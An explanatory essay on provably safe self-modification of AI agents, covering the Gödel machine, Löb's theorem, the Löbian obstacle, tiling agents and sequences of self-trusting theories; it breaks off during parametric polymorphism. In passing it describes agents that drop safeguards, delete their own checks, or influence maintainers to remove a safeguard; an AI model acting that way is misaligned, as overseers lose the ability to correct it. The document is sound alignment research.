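# Provably safe self-modification: the obstacle from Löb's theorem, the conditions for a guarantee, and what logical induction adds

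## What does it mean for an agent to modify itself safely?

Provably safe self-modification is a problem in the theory of artificial agents that draws on mathematical logic and decision theory. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a robot, or an idealised reasoner that exists only on paper. An agent that runs on a computer and can write to its own memory may be able to change the program that chooses its actions. The problem is to find conditions under which such an agent can know, before it makes a change, that the changed agent will still serve the original goal. Much of the work concerns agents that act on mathematical proofs, and for these agents Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, blocks the most natural solution.

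### Rewriting oneself as building a successor

Suppose a program runs the heating of a warehouse, and its goal is that the water pipes never freeze. If it overwrites its own code, the old program stops and a new one takes over the same boiler and thermometers. The effect on the pipes would be the same if the old program loaded the new code onto a second computer and switched itself off. Self-modification is therefore a special case of building a successor. The *parent* is the agent that decides on the change, and the *successor* is the agent that results from it. In self-modification, the successor replaces the parent. The difficulty is that the parent's last chance to object comes before the successor has done anything.

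A rewrite can lose the goal, for example if the new code keeps the fuel bill low but neglects the pipes. It can also keep the goal but lower the standard for acting, so that the new program guesses whether the pipes will stay above zero, where the old one had to show that they would before it switched the boiler off. The loss that is hardest to notice occurs when a successor has the right goal and standard but accepts any rewrite expected to run faster, because its own successor can then drop both. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the general point that a desirable property seldom persists in isolation, since the argument that it will persist relies on other features of the agent that must persist too. Researchers therefore usually need to study the agent's whole design.

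### Proof and truth in arithmetic

The parent must justify its verdict on the successor, and formal proof is the strictest kind of justification. A *theory* T is a set of axioms from which an agent derives its beliefs by fixed rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover 0, the operation S that takes each number to the next, addition, and multiplication, and they include a principle of induction. The number 1 is written S0, and 2 is written SS0. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y).

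A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Here, slightly abbreviated, is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

- S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), by the axiom for x + Sy
- S0 + 0 = S0, by the axiom for x + 0
- S0 + S0 = SS0, by putting the second line into the first

A short program can check a formal proof step by step, without any insight. This is much of the reason proofs are useful for an agent about to rewrite itself.

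Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to express sentences about proofs as sentences about numbers. Each symbol gets a code number, and a string of codes is packed into a single number. One way to do this is to use the codes as exponents of successive primes, so that 3, 1, 2 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. A whole proof then becomes one very large number, and we can calculate whether a given number encodes a proof of a given sentence. The *provability statement* □φ is the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of φ from the axioms of T". For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because the proof above, written out in full, has such a number as its code. It is a different sentence from 1 + 1 = 2, which says nothing about proofs.

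T is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Adding the axiom 1 + 1 = 3 to Peano arithmetic makes it inconsistent. Together with the proof above, the new axiom gives SS0 = SSS0. Numbers with the same next number are equal, so it follows that 0 = S0. But by another axiom, 0 is not the next number after any number. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent with an inconsistent theory can prove that any rewrite is safe.

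T is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. A theory whose only axiom is 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent, since nothing else in it determines what 1 + 1 equals, but it is unsound because the axiom is false. T has to express its own soundness as a separate claim for each sentence φ: "if φ is provable in T, then φ", or □φ → φ. The whole collection is the *soundness schema*. For φ = "1 + 1 = 2", the claim is trivial. For φ = "switching the boiler off now is harmless", it is the belief a parent needs to rely on proofs that a successor will find later. But by Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only for those φ that it already proves.

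### Approving a successor without predicting it

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its exact moves, because if they could, they would have been able to play at its level themselves. They still had good reason to believe that it would try to win, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations and scored positions. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, points out that a person can become more certain of how a game will end while becoming less certain of the program's next move.

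Like its programmers, an agent that builds a smarter agent cannot predict in detail what its successor will do. *New report*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that a parent agent that could do so would already be as smart as the successor. The *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, therefore holds that a parent should trust its successor by general reasoning, without predicting its particular actions. In formal work, this means the parent may prove "for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe", but may not go through the actions one at a time. If the successor were a table of a hundred situations and responses, the parent could approve it row by row, but we would learn nothing from such a model about successors too clever to tabulate.

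The principle is also why so much of this literature concerns proofs. Rational agents are usually modelled as maximising expected utility, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest value when weighted by probability. Fallenstein and Soares hold that this framework fails to reflect the principle. They doubt that real agents would act on formal proofs alone, and defend proof only as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. This leaves open how much of the trouble with proofs would remain for an agent that reasons differently.

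### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gave the classic design for an agent that rewrites itself based on proofs. The machine starts with a program, p(1), made up of a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary algorithm that learns from rewards, even a mediocre one. The machine's goal is to maximize a utility function u, typically the reward it can expect to collect from the present step to the end of its lifetime. This takes computation time into account, since each step spent searching uses up part of that lifetime.

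The searcher works from a set of axioms, A, which p(1) contains. They describe how the hardware passes from one state to the next, what resources actions use, which inputs count as reward, and what the designer assumes about the environment. They also include the usual mathematics of numbers and probabilities, the function u, and the text of p(1) itself. A program can contain its own description in the same way that some programs can print their own source code.

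The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, because listing all proofs in order of size would take time exponential in the size of the proof sought. Each program gets a share of the time proportional to a probability that the designer sets at the start. A program can lengthen a proof only through special instructions, such as appending an axiom or applying a rule to two earlier lines, so it cannot write an invalid step. Another instruction adds a time-stamped reading of the machine's own memory to the proof as a theorem. This lets the machine run a calculation and use the result when deducing it would take longer.

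These programs also propose a piece of code, *switchprog*, that would carry out the rewrite. Before it can run, the searcher has to reach a *target theorem*, a line of the form

u(state at time t, with the switch on) > u(state at time t, with the switch off).

If the switch is on, control passes to switchprog; otherwise the present program keeps looking for other rewrites. Once the searcher has such a line, a fixed routine checks that time t has not yet passed, sets the switch, waits until t, and transfers control to switchprog. Switchprog may then overwrite nearly everything, including the proof searcher. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine changes as soon as it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

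Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is meant to rule out the possibility that the machine makes a small improvement and so misses a larger one. The value of leaving the switch off already includes every better rewrite that the searcher might still find, so a proof that switching has a higher value also shows that it is better than waiting. Schmidhuber gives a similar reply to readers who ask what stops later rewrites from being destructive. Because u covers the rest of the machine's life, the first rewrite goes ahead only if it is provably useful with all the later ones taken into account.

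The optimality is relative to u, to A and to the initial search method. If u is a bad goal, the machine will still pursue it effectively. If A is too weak to prove that a change is an improvement, the machine won't make it, and Schmidhuber grants that in some contrived environments it would never prove a target theorem. His theorem also assumes only that A is consistent. To guarantee that a provably better change is better in the real world, A must also be sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Suppose the heating program's axioms include the claim that the boiler restarts within a minute, when the actual boiler takes an hour. The axioms can be consistent and the proof valid, and the pipes can still freeze.

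The design also doesn't protect everything a parent might want to preserve. The goal, u, is fairly secure because the machine can replace it only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old u. The machine's standard for acting and its ability to vet further changes have no such protection. For example, the machine may delete its proof searcher if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, though Schmidhuber expects this only in uninteresting environments.

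Schmidhuber's answer about later rewrites also requires a single proof to establish a lot. A successor that keeps the design will act on its own proofs, from A or something close to it, and the parent has to show in advance that acting on them will turn out well. This seems very close to requiring the soundness schema. Schmidhuber discusses limits that follow from theorems of Gödel, Rice and Blum, but does not discuss Löb's theorem.

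More than twenty years later, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Schmidhuber, describes the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling of self-improvement. The systems it reviews are language models equipped with prompts, memory and tools. They change themselves in response to signals from experience, without first proving anything about the change. Recent systems named after the Gödel machine do the same.

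### Safe, provably safe, and without a motive

A guarantee of safe self-modification may mean that the change is safe, that the agent can prove it is safe, or that the agent does not want to make an unsafe change.

A change can be safe without a proof. Suppose the heating program could adopt a faster scheduling routine that works correctly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, meaning that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the change is safe, whether or not the program can prove it, but a program that requires a proof may have to reject it. A change can also be unsafe despite a valid proof, as in the boiler example. Soundness rules out that second case. However, no consistent theory that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, proves every arithmetical truth, so some safe changes may always be unprovable.

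Whether an agent would change its own goal is a separate question. Stephen Omohundro and Schmidhuber both argued that an agent that judges the future by its present goal has no reason to build a successor with a different goal, because it will expect that successor to do worse by the present one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a formal version of this argument, in which an agent whose choices include its own future policy does not choose to alter its utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues looked for where the argument fails and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences of its modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

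*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) names common learning methods that violate these restrictions. A model-free agent, which learns the value of actions from past rewards without modelling what comes next, does not evaluate future scenarios by its current goal. Q-learning, which estimates the value of an action as if the best choices would follow, does not predict how a modification will affect the agent's later behaviour. The review adds that the reward function must not favour self-modification, and warns that this condition may fail when the agent has learned its reward function.

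Demski and colleagues define two terms for the absence of a motive to make a change. A parent *trusts* a successor if it does not prefer to alter the successor, given the opportunity. This claim means little unless we specify the possible alterations. A heating program that can change only the typeface of its log file will trust its successor in every respect that matters, simply because it can't change anything else. A property of an agent *tiles* if the agent has no motive to remove it from its later selves or successors, even when the available alterations include some that would remove it. The word comes from tilings of the plane, where one shape repeats without end.

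Demski and colleagues want trust in this sense, not just locked code, because a capable system with a motive to remove a safeguard might do so directly or by influencing the people who maintain it. Yet an agent that tiles can still be dangerous, since a parent with a harmful goal will accept a successor that shares it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that an agent with a good goal and no wish to change it can also corrupt that goal by accident while trying to improve itself.

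## Why can a proof-based agent not trust an equal successor?

Before a Gödel machine rewrites itself into a successor with the same design, it has to know that acting on the successor's proofs will turn out well. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this requirement in a small logical model, in which a parent agent and its successor share a theory T and act only on proofs from it. The parent cannot approve the successor, even though it knows exactly how the successor works.

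In his announcement of the draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky explains why the model uses proofs. If every rewrite carries an independent chance of disaster, the total risk grows with the number of rewrites. Valid proofs from true axioms add no such risk. Yudkowsky concedes that the model is very far from a realistic AI, and compares it to a description of perfect chess play with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build Deep Blue from that description, but a person who cannot give it has misunderstood something about chess. A commenter objected that logical agents are only one of many ways to model a self-improving system, and that a growing economy or a chess program that tunes its own scoring would be no worse. The reply was that a precise model at least lets people state what fails and why. That seems right, but the result below is therefore about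 agents that insist on proof.

### Two registers

Two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number, are enough to illustrate the model. The goal, G, is for the two numbers to have sum 8 and product 12, so they must be 2 and 6, in either order. Reaching G earns $20, leaving the registers untouched earns $0, and any other outcome costs $1,000. With these stakes, a guess pays on average only if it is right more than 98 percent of the time.

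The successor, A0, may write one pair of numbers into the registers, and then it stops. It takes an action a only after finding a proof in T of "if A0 takes a, then G". T describes A0's code and the registers, so the proof for 2 and 6 is short: after the write, the registers hold 2 and 6, 2 + 6 = 8, and 2 × 6 = 12. For 3 and 5, the product is 15, so A0 should never find a proof. If it finds no proof for any pair, it leaves the registers unchanged.

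The parent, A1, also reasons in T. It builds A0 only if T proves that the result will be either G or the harmless default of untouched registers.

This problem is so easy that A1 could trace A0's program step by step and see it write 2 and 6. The Vingean principle excludes that shortcut, so A1 has to reason about all of A0's possible actions at once. Assuming that A1 has built A0, the argument it needs goes like this:

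1. For every action a, if A0 takes a, then □(if A0 takes a, then G). A1 reads this off A0's code, in which the write instruction runs only after a proof checker has accepted such a proof.
2. For every action a, if □(if A0 takes a, then G), then it is true that if A0 takes a, then G. **This step needs the soundness schema.**
3. For every action a, if A0 takes a, then if A0 takes a, then G. This joins lines 1 and 2.
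4. For every action a, if A0 takes a, then G. The repeated condition in line 3 was redundant.
5. If A0 takes no action, the registers stay untouched. This follows from the description of the hardware.
6. Either G holds or the registers are untouched, because A0 takes some action or none.

Line 2 covers every action with a single variable, so it uses a slightly stronger, quantified form of the soundness schema: "for every n, if φ(n) is provable in T, then φ(n)", where φ(n) is a statement about the number n. The ordinary schema is the special case in which φ does not mention n, so if T cannot prove the ordinary schema, it cannot prove the quantified one either.

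A1 gets stuck here because it has to decide before A0 has searched for any proof. If A0 could hand over its finished proof about 2 and 6, A1 could check the lines and reach the same conclusion, since A1 also acts on proofs from T. But A1 knows only that some proof will exist for whatever A0 does, so it needs a general rule that lets it infer that a conclusion is true from the fact that a proof of it exists.

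### Löb's theorem and its proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem that denies A1 this licence to a question from the logician Leon Henkin in 1952. Gödel had used a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Henkin wanted to know what follows if a sentence asserts its own provability instead. Three years later Martin Löb gave an answer that covers much more than Henkin's case:

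If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

A sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability meets the condition automatically, so T proves it. That settles Henkin's question.

Löb's proof relies on three facts about provability in T:

- The recording rule: if T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify by calculation that it is correct.
- The combining rule: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
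- The inner recording rule: T proves □A → □□A. This is the recording rule again, but now as a theorem of T.

It also needs a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Such sentences exist because Gödel numbering lets a sentence contain instructions for calculating its own code number.

Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of the following lines.

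1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is one half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). T has proved line 1, so by the recording rule it proves that line 1 is provable.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). By the combining rule, a proof of ψ joined to the proof of line 1 gives a proof of □ψ → φ.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This applies the combining rule once more, to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. This is the inner recording rule.
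6. □ψ → □φ. Line 5 supplies the extra condition in line 4, so if ψ is provable, φ is provable.
7. □ψ → φ. The assumption □φ → φ takes us from "φ is provable" to φ. No other line uses the assumption.
8. ψ. Line 7 is exactly what ψ states, so the other half of the equivalence gives ψ.
9. □ψ. T has just proved ψ, and the recording rule applies.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox. Replacing "provable" with "true" turns ψ into "if this sentence is true, then φ", and ordinary reasoning about truth then proves any φ. T avoids the paradox because it has no general rule for inferring φ from □φ. Adding such a rule for T's own proofs brings the paradox back.

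The argument doesn't require □ to be about arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, uses the logician Raymond Smullyan's parallel between reasoners who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. In the most popular logics of knowledge and belief, □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" and obeys the same three rules. Logics of knowledge usually have a further axiom, that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic also contains sentences like ψ, the agent knows everything, including contradictions. A defender can reply that these logics leave such sentences out. Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about self-referential sentences, which is a fair point, and that the usual definition of common knowledge is already self-referential. The second answer is less convincing, because that definition doesn't produce sentences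 like ψ, and logicians have consistent systems that combine common knowledge with the truth axiom.

### What the theorem does to A1

For any action a, let φ be "if A0 takes a, then G". By Löb's theorem, T proves the instance of line 2 for a only if it already proves φ. So A1 can rely on A0's future proof about an action only if T already proves φ for that action. If T proved line 2 for all pairs, it would also prove "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G". A0 might find that proof before the one for 2 and 6, write 3 and 5, and lose $1,000.

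A1 runs into Löb's theorem because A0's proofs come from A1's own theory, T, so a general claim about A0's reliability is also a claim about T. MIRI gave a similar explanation when it introduced Patrick LaVictoire's expository report on why so many MIRI papers cite this 1955 theorem. It said the theorem illustrates the self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

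One way to loosen A0's standard, so that A1 needs less, ends up permitting every action. It calls an action *acceptable* if it achieves G or if T proves that it is acceptable. The definition is circular, but Gödel's numbering allows it. A1 can now easily prove that provably acceptable actions are acceptable, because this follows from the definition. But this is the premise of Löb's theorem, with φ = "writing 3 and 5 is acceptable", so T proves that writing 3 and 5 is acceptable. The same argument works for every other action, so trusting A0 to do only acceptable things would not rule out any action.

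Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* derives it by taking φ to be "0 = 1". Suppose T proves its own consistency in the form "0 = 1 is not provable". An implication with a false first half is true, so T also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

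The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out that an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too, so such a proof in T would give little reason to trust T. According to the notes, Gödel's theorem matters because it limits what one theory can prove about another. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of powerful theories, in which most of mathematics can be carried out, from a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. Gödel's theorem rules this out, because the consistency of the powerful theory would imply that of the weaker one, and the weaker theory would then prove its own consistency.

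A1 is in a position like Hilbert's. If A0's theory includes everything in T, then proving that A0's theory is sound would also prove that T is sound, and T cannot do that. So A1 can't use such a proof to approve a successor whose theory is as strong as T or stronger. A proof-based agent therefore appears able to approve only successors that use weaker mathematics than its own, which is called the *Löbian obstacle*. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an encyclopedia entry, uses the term for the inability to form this kind of trust. Some constructions do let a chain of agents avoid this loss of strength, but they have drawbacks.

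### Stronger theories and finite chains

From outside the model, we may well believe that T is sound. If T is Peano arithmetic, for example, its axioms look plainly true of the whole numbers. We can then add the quantified soundness schema for T as new axioms, which gives a stronger theory, T+1. This theory is sound if T is, and it includes line 2 of A1's argument as an axiom. A parent that reasons in T+1 can therefore approve A0, which reasons in T.

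The new axioms cover only proofs from T. T+1 has more axioms and therefore more proofs, and by Löb's theorem it cannot prove that these are reliable. A theory whose schema covered all its own proofs, including those that use the schema, would be inconsistent. But we can repeat the previous step to get T+2, which is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1. T+3 adds the schema for T+2, and so on.

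An agent in T+3 can approve a successor in T+2, which can approve one in T+1, which can approve one in T. After these three handovers, the last agent has the same problem as A1. Starting from T+1,000,000 allows a million handovers before the same problem arises.

Logicians can continue the sequence past the finite numbers. T+ω contains the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and every later T+n. For each particular n, it proves the soundness schema for T+n. It cannot prove the single general claim that all of these theories are sound, since that would amount to proving its own soundness. An agent that reasons in T+ω must therefore give its successor T+n for some specific n. It can make n as large as it likes, but its choice fixes the maximum length of the chain from then on. Adding the soundness schema for T+ω gives T+(ω+1), and the sequence continues in the same way.

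The labels on these theories are *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω, ω² and ω^ω. In a sequence of theories T+α, labelled in a suitable standard notation for ordinals, a parent in T+α can use this method to approve a successor only in some T+β where β is smaller than α. Every chain of successors must therefore end, because every non-empty collection of ordinals has a smallest member, and the ordinals in an endless descending chain would not. An agent can start from as large an ordinal as it likes to allow longer chains, but no ordinal allows an endless one.

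### What a weaker theory loses

A weaker theory in this sequence can lack theorems of ordinary mathematics as well as claims about proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested Goodstein sequences as an example but noted that they had not checked it. The example is correct if T+1 contains the quantified soundness schema.

To build a Goodstein sequence, we write a whole number as a sum of powers of 2 and write the exponents in the same way. We then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue with larger bases until we reach 0. Starting from 3 = 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 = 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This second sequence keeps growing for a very long time, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million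 digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base at each step with ω, so that each number corresponds to an ordinal. For example, 4 = 2² corresponds to ω^ω, and the next term, 26 = 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, corresponds to the smaller ordinal ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals therefore keep decreasing even while the numbers grow, so the sequence must end for the same reason that a chain of agents must.

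Let T be Peano arithmetic (PA). For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, because the ordinals in that sequence all lie below some finite tower of ω's, and PA can rule out an infinite descent below any given tower. But taller towers need longer proofs, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that, if PA is consistent, no single proof in PA covers all starting numbers.

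PA can nevertheless prove that, for every n, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. In PA+1, the quantified soundness schema lets us remove "PA proves that" from this statement, which leaves Goodstein's theorem. PA+1 therefore proves a theorem that PA does not.

Weaker additions to PA would not have been enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. Adding the claim that PA is consistent isn't enough, although people sometimes explain the example that way. Neither is adding the ordinary soundness schema, which covers one sentence at a time. If PA proves φ, then the schema's claim □φ → φ follows from φ itself. Otherwise, it follows from the true statement that no number encodes a proof of φ. Adding true statements of the form "no number has this checkable property" never lets PA prove that a computation halts on all inputs if it grows faster than every computation PA could already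 prove halts on all inputs. Goodstein sequences take longer to finish than any of those computations.

Suppose a parent in PA+1 builds a successor in PA, and the successor later considers a subroutine that accepts any number from a user and runs its Goodstein sequence down to 0. The parent could have proved once that the subroutine always finishes, but the successor has to find a new proof for each number. The parent gave up the ability to prove the general claim in order to approve the successor, and successors further down the sequence of theories lose more.

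### Why the obstacle is not undecidability

A1 can choose a successor that is easy to analyse, so Rice's theorem does not explain the obstacle here. That theorem, from the early 1950s, implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will behave safely, unless "safely" covers all behaviour or none. It limits a checker that must give a verdict on any code it receives.

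A1 may know every line of A0's code, and T proves everything A1's argument requires about how that code works. The step T cannot prove is about T itself. If A1 reasons in T+1 instead of T, it can complete its argument in six lines. Stronger axioms would not help if the obstacle were undecidability, because no extra axioms could produce the universal checker that Rice's theorem excludes.

In the register example, suppose A0 writes 3 and 5. Then T proves "if A0 writes 3 and 5, then G". A0's run up to that point is a finite calculation, so T also proves that A0 writes 3 and 5, and therefore proves G. But T also proves that the product of the registers is now 15 and that G is false, so T is inconsistent. A1 can carry out this argument within T for all wrong pairs at once, and conclude that A0 will make a mistake only if T is inconsistent. The only other fact A1 needs to approve A0 is that T is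 consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, T cannot prove this if it is consistent.

Consistency is enough here because a short calculation shows whether two numbers are right, so a proof of a false claim about them would lead to a contradiction. Some goals require more than consistency. Since PA cannot prove its own consistency, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to it produces a theory that is still consistent. This theory proves that a search through all proofs in PA will eventually find a contradiction. An agent whose goal is to start a search that succeeds could act on that proof and start a search that never ends, and no contradiction in its theory would ever expose the mistake.

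## Can a chain of agents keep the same mathematics?

Every chain in the hierarchy T+α comes to an end, and its members lose theorems along the way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper looks for something better, and it has four demands:

- *Indefinitely tiling trust*: a parent can approve a successor of its own design, which can approve another, with no limit on the number of generations and no loss of mathematical strength.
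- *Reflectively coherent quantified belief*: an agent that believes it can prove φ(n) for every number n also believes that φ(n) holds for every n. An agent that reasons in PA fails here because of Goodstein's theorem.
- *Reflective trust*: an agent can rely on its own future reasoning, so it has grounds for letting itself go on running.
- *Naturalistic trust*: an agent can learn from other reasoners it comes across in the world, roughly as people learn from a calculator.

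A theory that contained its own soundness schema would satisfy all four, but it would also be inconsistent.

### Trusting only the next theory

Löb's theorem leaves open whether a theory could prove the soundness schema for a different theory that is about equally strong. In an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each could consist of PA and the quantified soundness schema for the next. A parent that reasons in T₀ could then approve a successor that reasons in T₁, which could approve one that reasons in T₂, and the chain would never run out of theories because the indices increase.

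The definition is circular, because each theory depends on a later one and there is no last theory to start from. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. The sequence therefore exists, but all of its theories are inconsistent. To show this, let λ be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

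1. Suppose PA proves λ.
2. Every Tₙ includes PA, so Tₙ proves λ too. In particular, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because its schema includes the claim "if Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".
4. Every Tₙ is therefore inconsistent, which is what λ states.

PA can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if λ is provable in PA, then λ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves λ. Since PA proves only true sentences, every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

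PA must be able to prove, as a single statement, that line 3 holds for all n. This is easy here because the theories differ only in their numbering. With Herreshoff's repair, line 3 is still true for each n, but PA can no longer prove the general statement.

### A condition that never fails

The repair uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (*ZF*), a standard set of axioms sufficient for almost all mathematics. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF". Tₙ now consists of PA and a conditional form of the schema: if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

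If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by calculation. To prove ψ(600), for example, one decodes 600 into a string of symbols and checks that the string is not a proof of a contradiction. T₆₀₀ can therefore drop the condition and use the whole soundness schema for T₆₀₁. With that schema, a parent using T₆₀₀ can approve a successor using T₆₀₁ by the six-line argument about the two registers.

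PA cannot prove ψ(n) for all n in a single proof. Such a proof would show that ZF is consistent, and therefore that PA is, since ZF proves everything PA does. So the argument that showed the simple sequence to be inconsistent no longer works.

This doesn't yet show that the new theories are consistent. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives a short proof for a closely related sequence, and the same reasoning works for Herreshoff's. Suppose ZF were inconsistent and the smallest number encoding a contradiction were 1,000. The condition in T₁₀₀₀ would be false, so its extra axioms would add nothing to PA. T₉₉₉ would then be PA with the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. T₉₉₈ would be PA+2, and T₀ would be PA+1,000. ZF can prove that every theory PA+n is consistent. It therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then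 T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

Now suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. Some finite proof in T₀ would end in a contradiction, and we could check it in ZF. ZF would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem ZF would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The later theories are also consistent, because T₀ proves everything they prove.

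### The false theorem

The drawback of Herreshoff's theories is that each one proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. Let σ be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves σ.
2. Every Tₙ includes PA, so Tₙ proves σ. In particular, it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent.
3. If ψ(n) is true, the extra axioms of Tₙ allow it to conclude that ZF is inconsistent.
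4. If ψ(n) is false, then n encodes a contradiction in ZF, so ZF is again inconsistent.
5. Tₙ therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent without having to know which case holds. Since this applies to every n, σ follows.

PA can again carry out the argument itself. By Löb's theorem it proves σ, so σ is true.

An agent that reasons in T₀ will therefore believe that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. It can rule out any number it checks, but it will still believe that some larger number encodes one. When the numbering of the theories reaches such a number, the theory at that point is equivalent to PA, and an agent that reasons in PA cannot approve a successor that also reasons in PA. The agent in T₀ therefore expects its line of successors to end, although the line can continue forever if ZF is consistent.

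The repair therefore satisfies indefinitely tiling trust, though the agent doesn't believe that it does. It fails to give the agent coherent beliefs about all numbers, because the agent can prove every case of ψ yet denies the general statement. That false belief could also lead the agent to start an endless search for a contradiction in ZF.

The repair preserves mathematical strength fairly well. Every Tₙ contains the soundness schema for a theory that includes PA, so every Tₙ proves Goodstein's theorem, and even a late successor can approve the subroutine that runs Goodstein sequences. Each handover still loses some strength, because Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency, which Tₙ could prove.

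A better choice of ψ would not remove the problem. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of the theories have only *nonstandard models*. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra elements after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory with only nonstandard models has at least one theorem that is false for the ordinary numbers. The paper's title refers to a related problem, in which an agent postpones a task forever because it trusts its successors to do it.

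One way to avoid false theorems is to assume less about the next theory. In the sequence Fallenstein constructed with Paul Christiano, the extra axiom of Tₙ is "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", where ψ now refers to ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. These theories are sound if ZFC is consistent. They also come close to keeping the same mathematics. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by its *proof-theoretic ordinal*, which is roughly the point up to which the theory can justify induction along the ordinals. Each theory in the sequence proves everything that the next one does, so the ordinals never rise. Ordinals cannot keep falling forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

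The drawback is that for some goals, such as starting a search that succeeds, a parent needs to know more than that its successor's theory is consistent. It also seems hard for a chain to pass on much more than consistency. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from the known result that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. The paper asks about sequences that no program can list, but a chain of agents that compute their successors would presumably not produce one.

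### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, which also appears in the 2013 paper, uses a single theory for all generations. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. The resulting theory, Tκ, also has the following axiom for each statement φ(x):

If κ > 0, then for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

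For example, suppose Tκ proves "the pipes will not freeze for κ hours". If κ is greater than 0, the axiom lets an agent conclude that the pipes will not freeze for κ − 1 hours. If the proved statement φ does not mention κ, replacing κ with κ − 1 changes nothing, so the agent can conclude φ itself as long as κ > 0.

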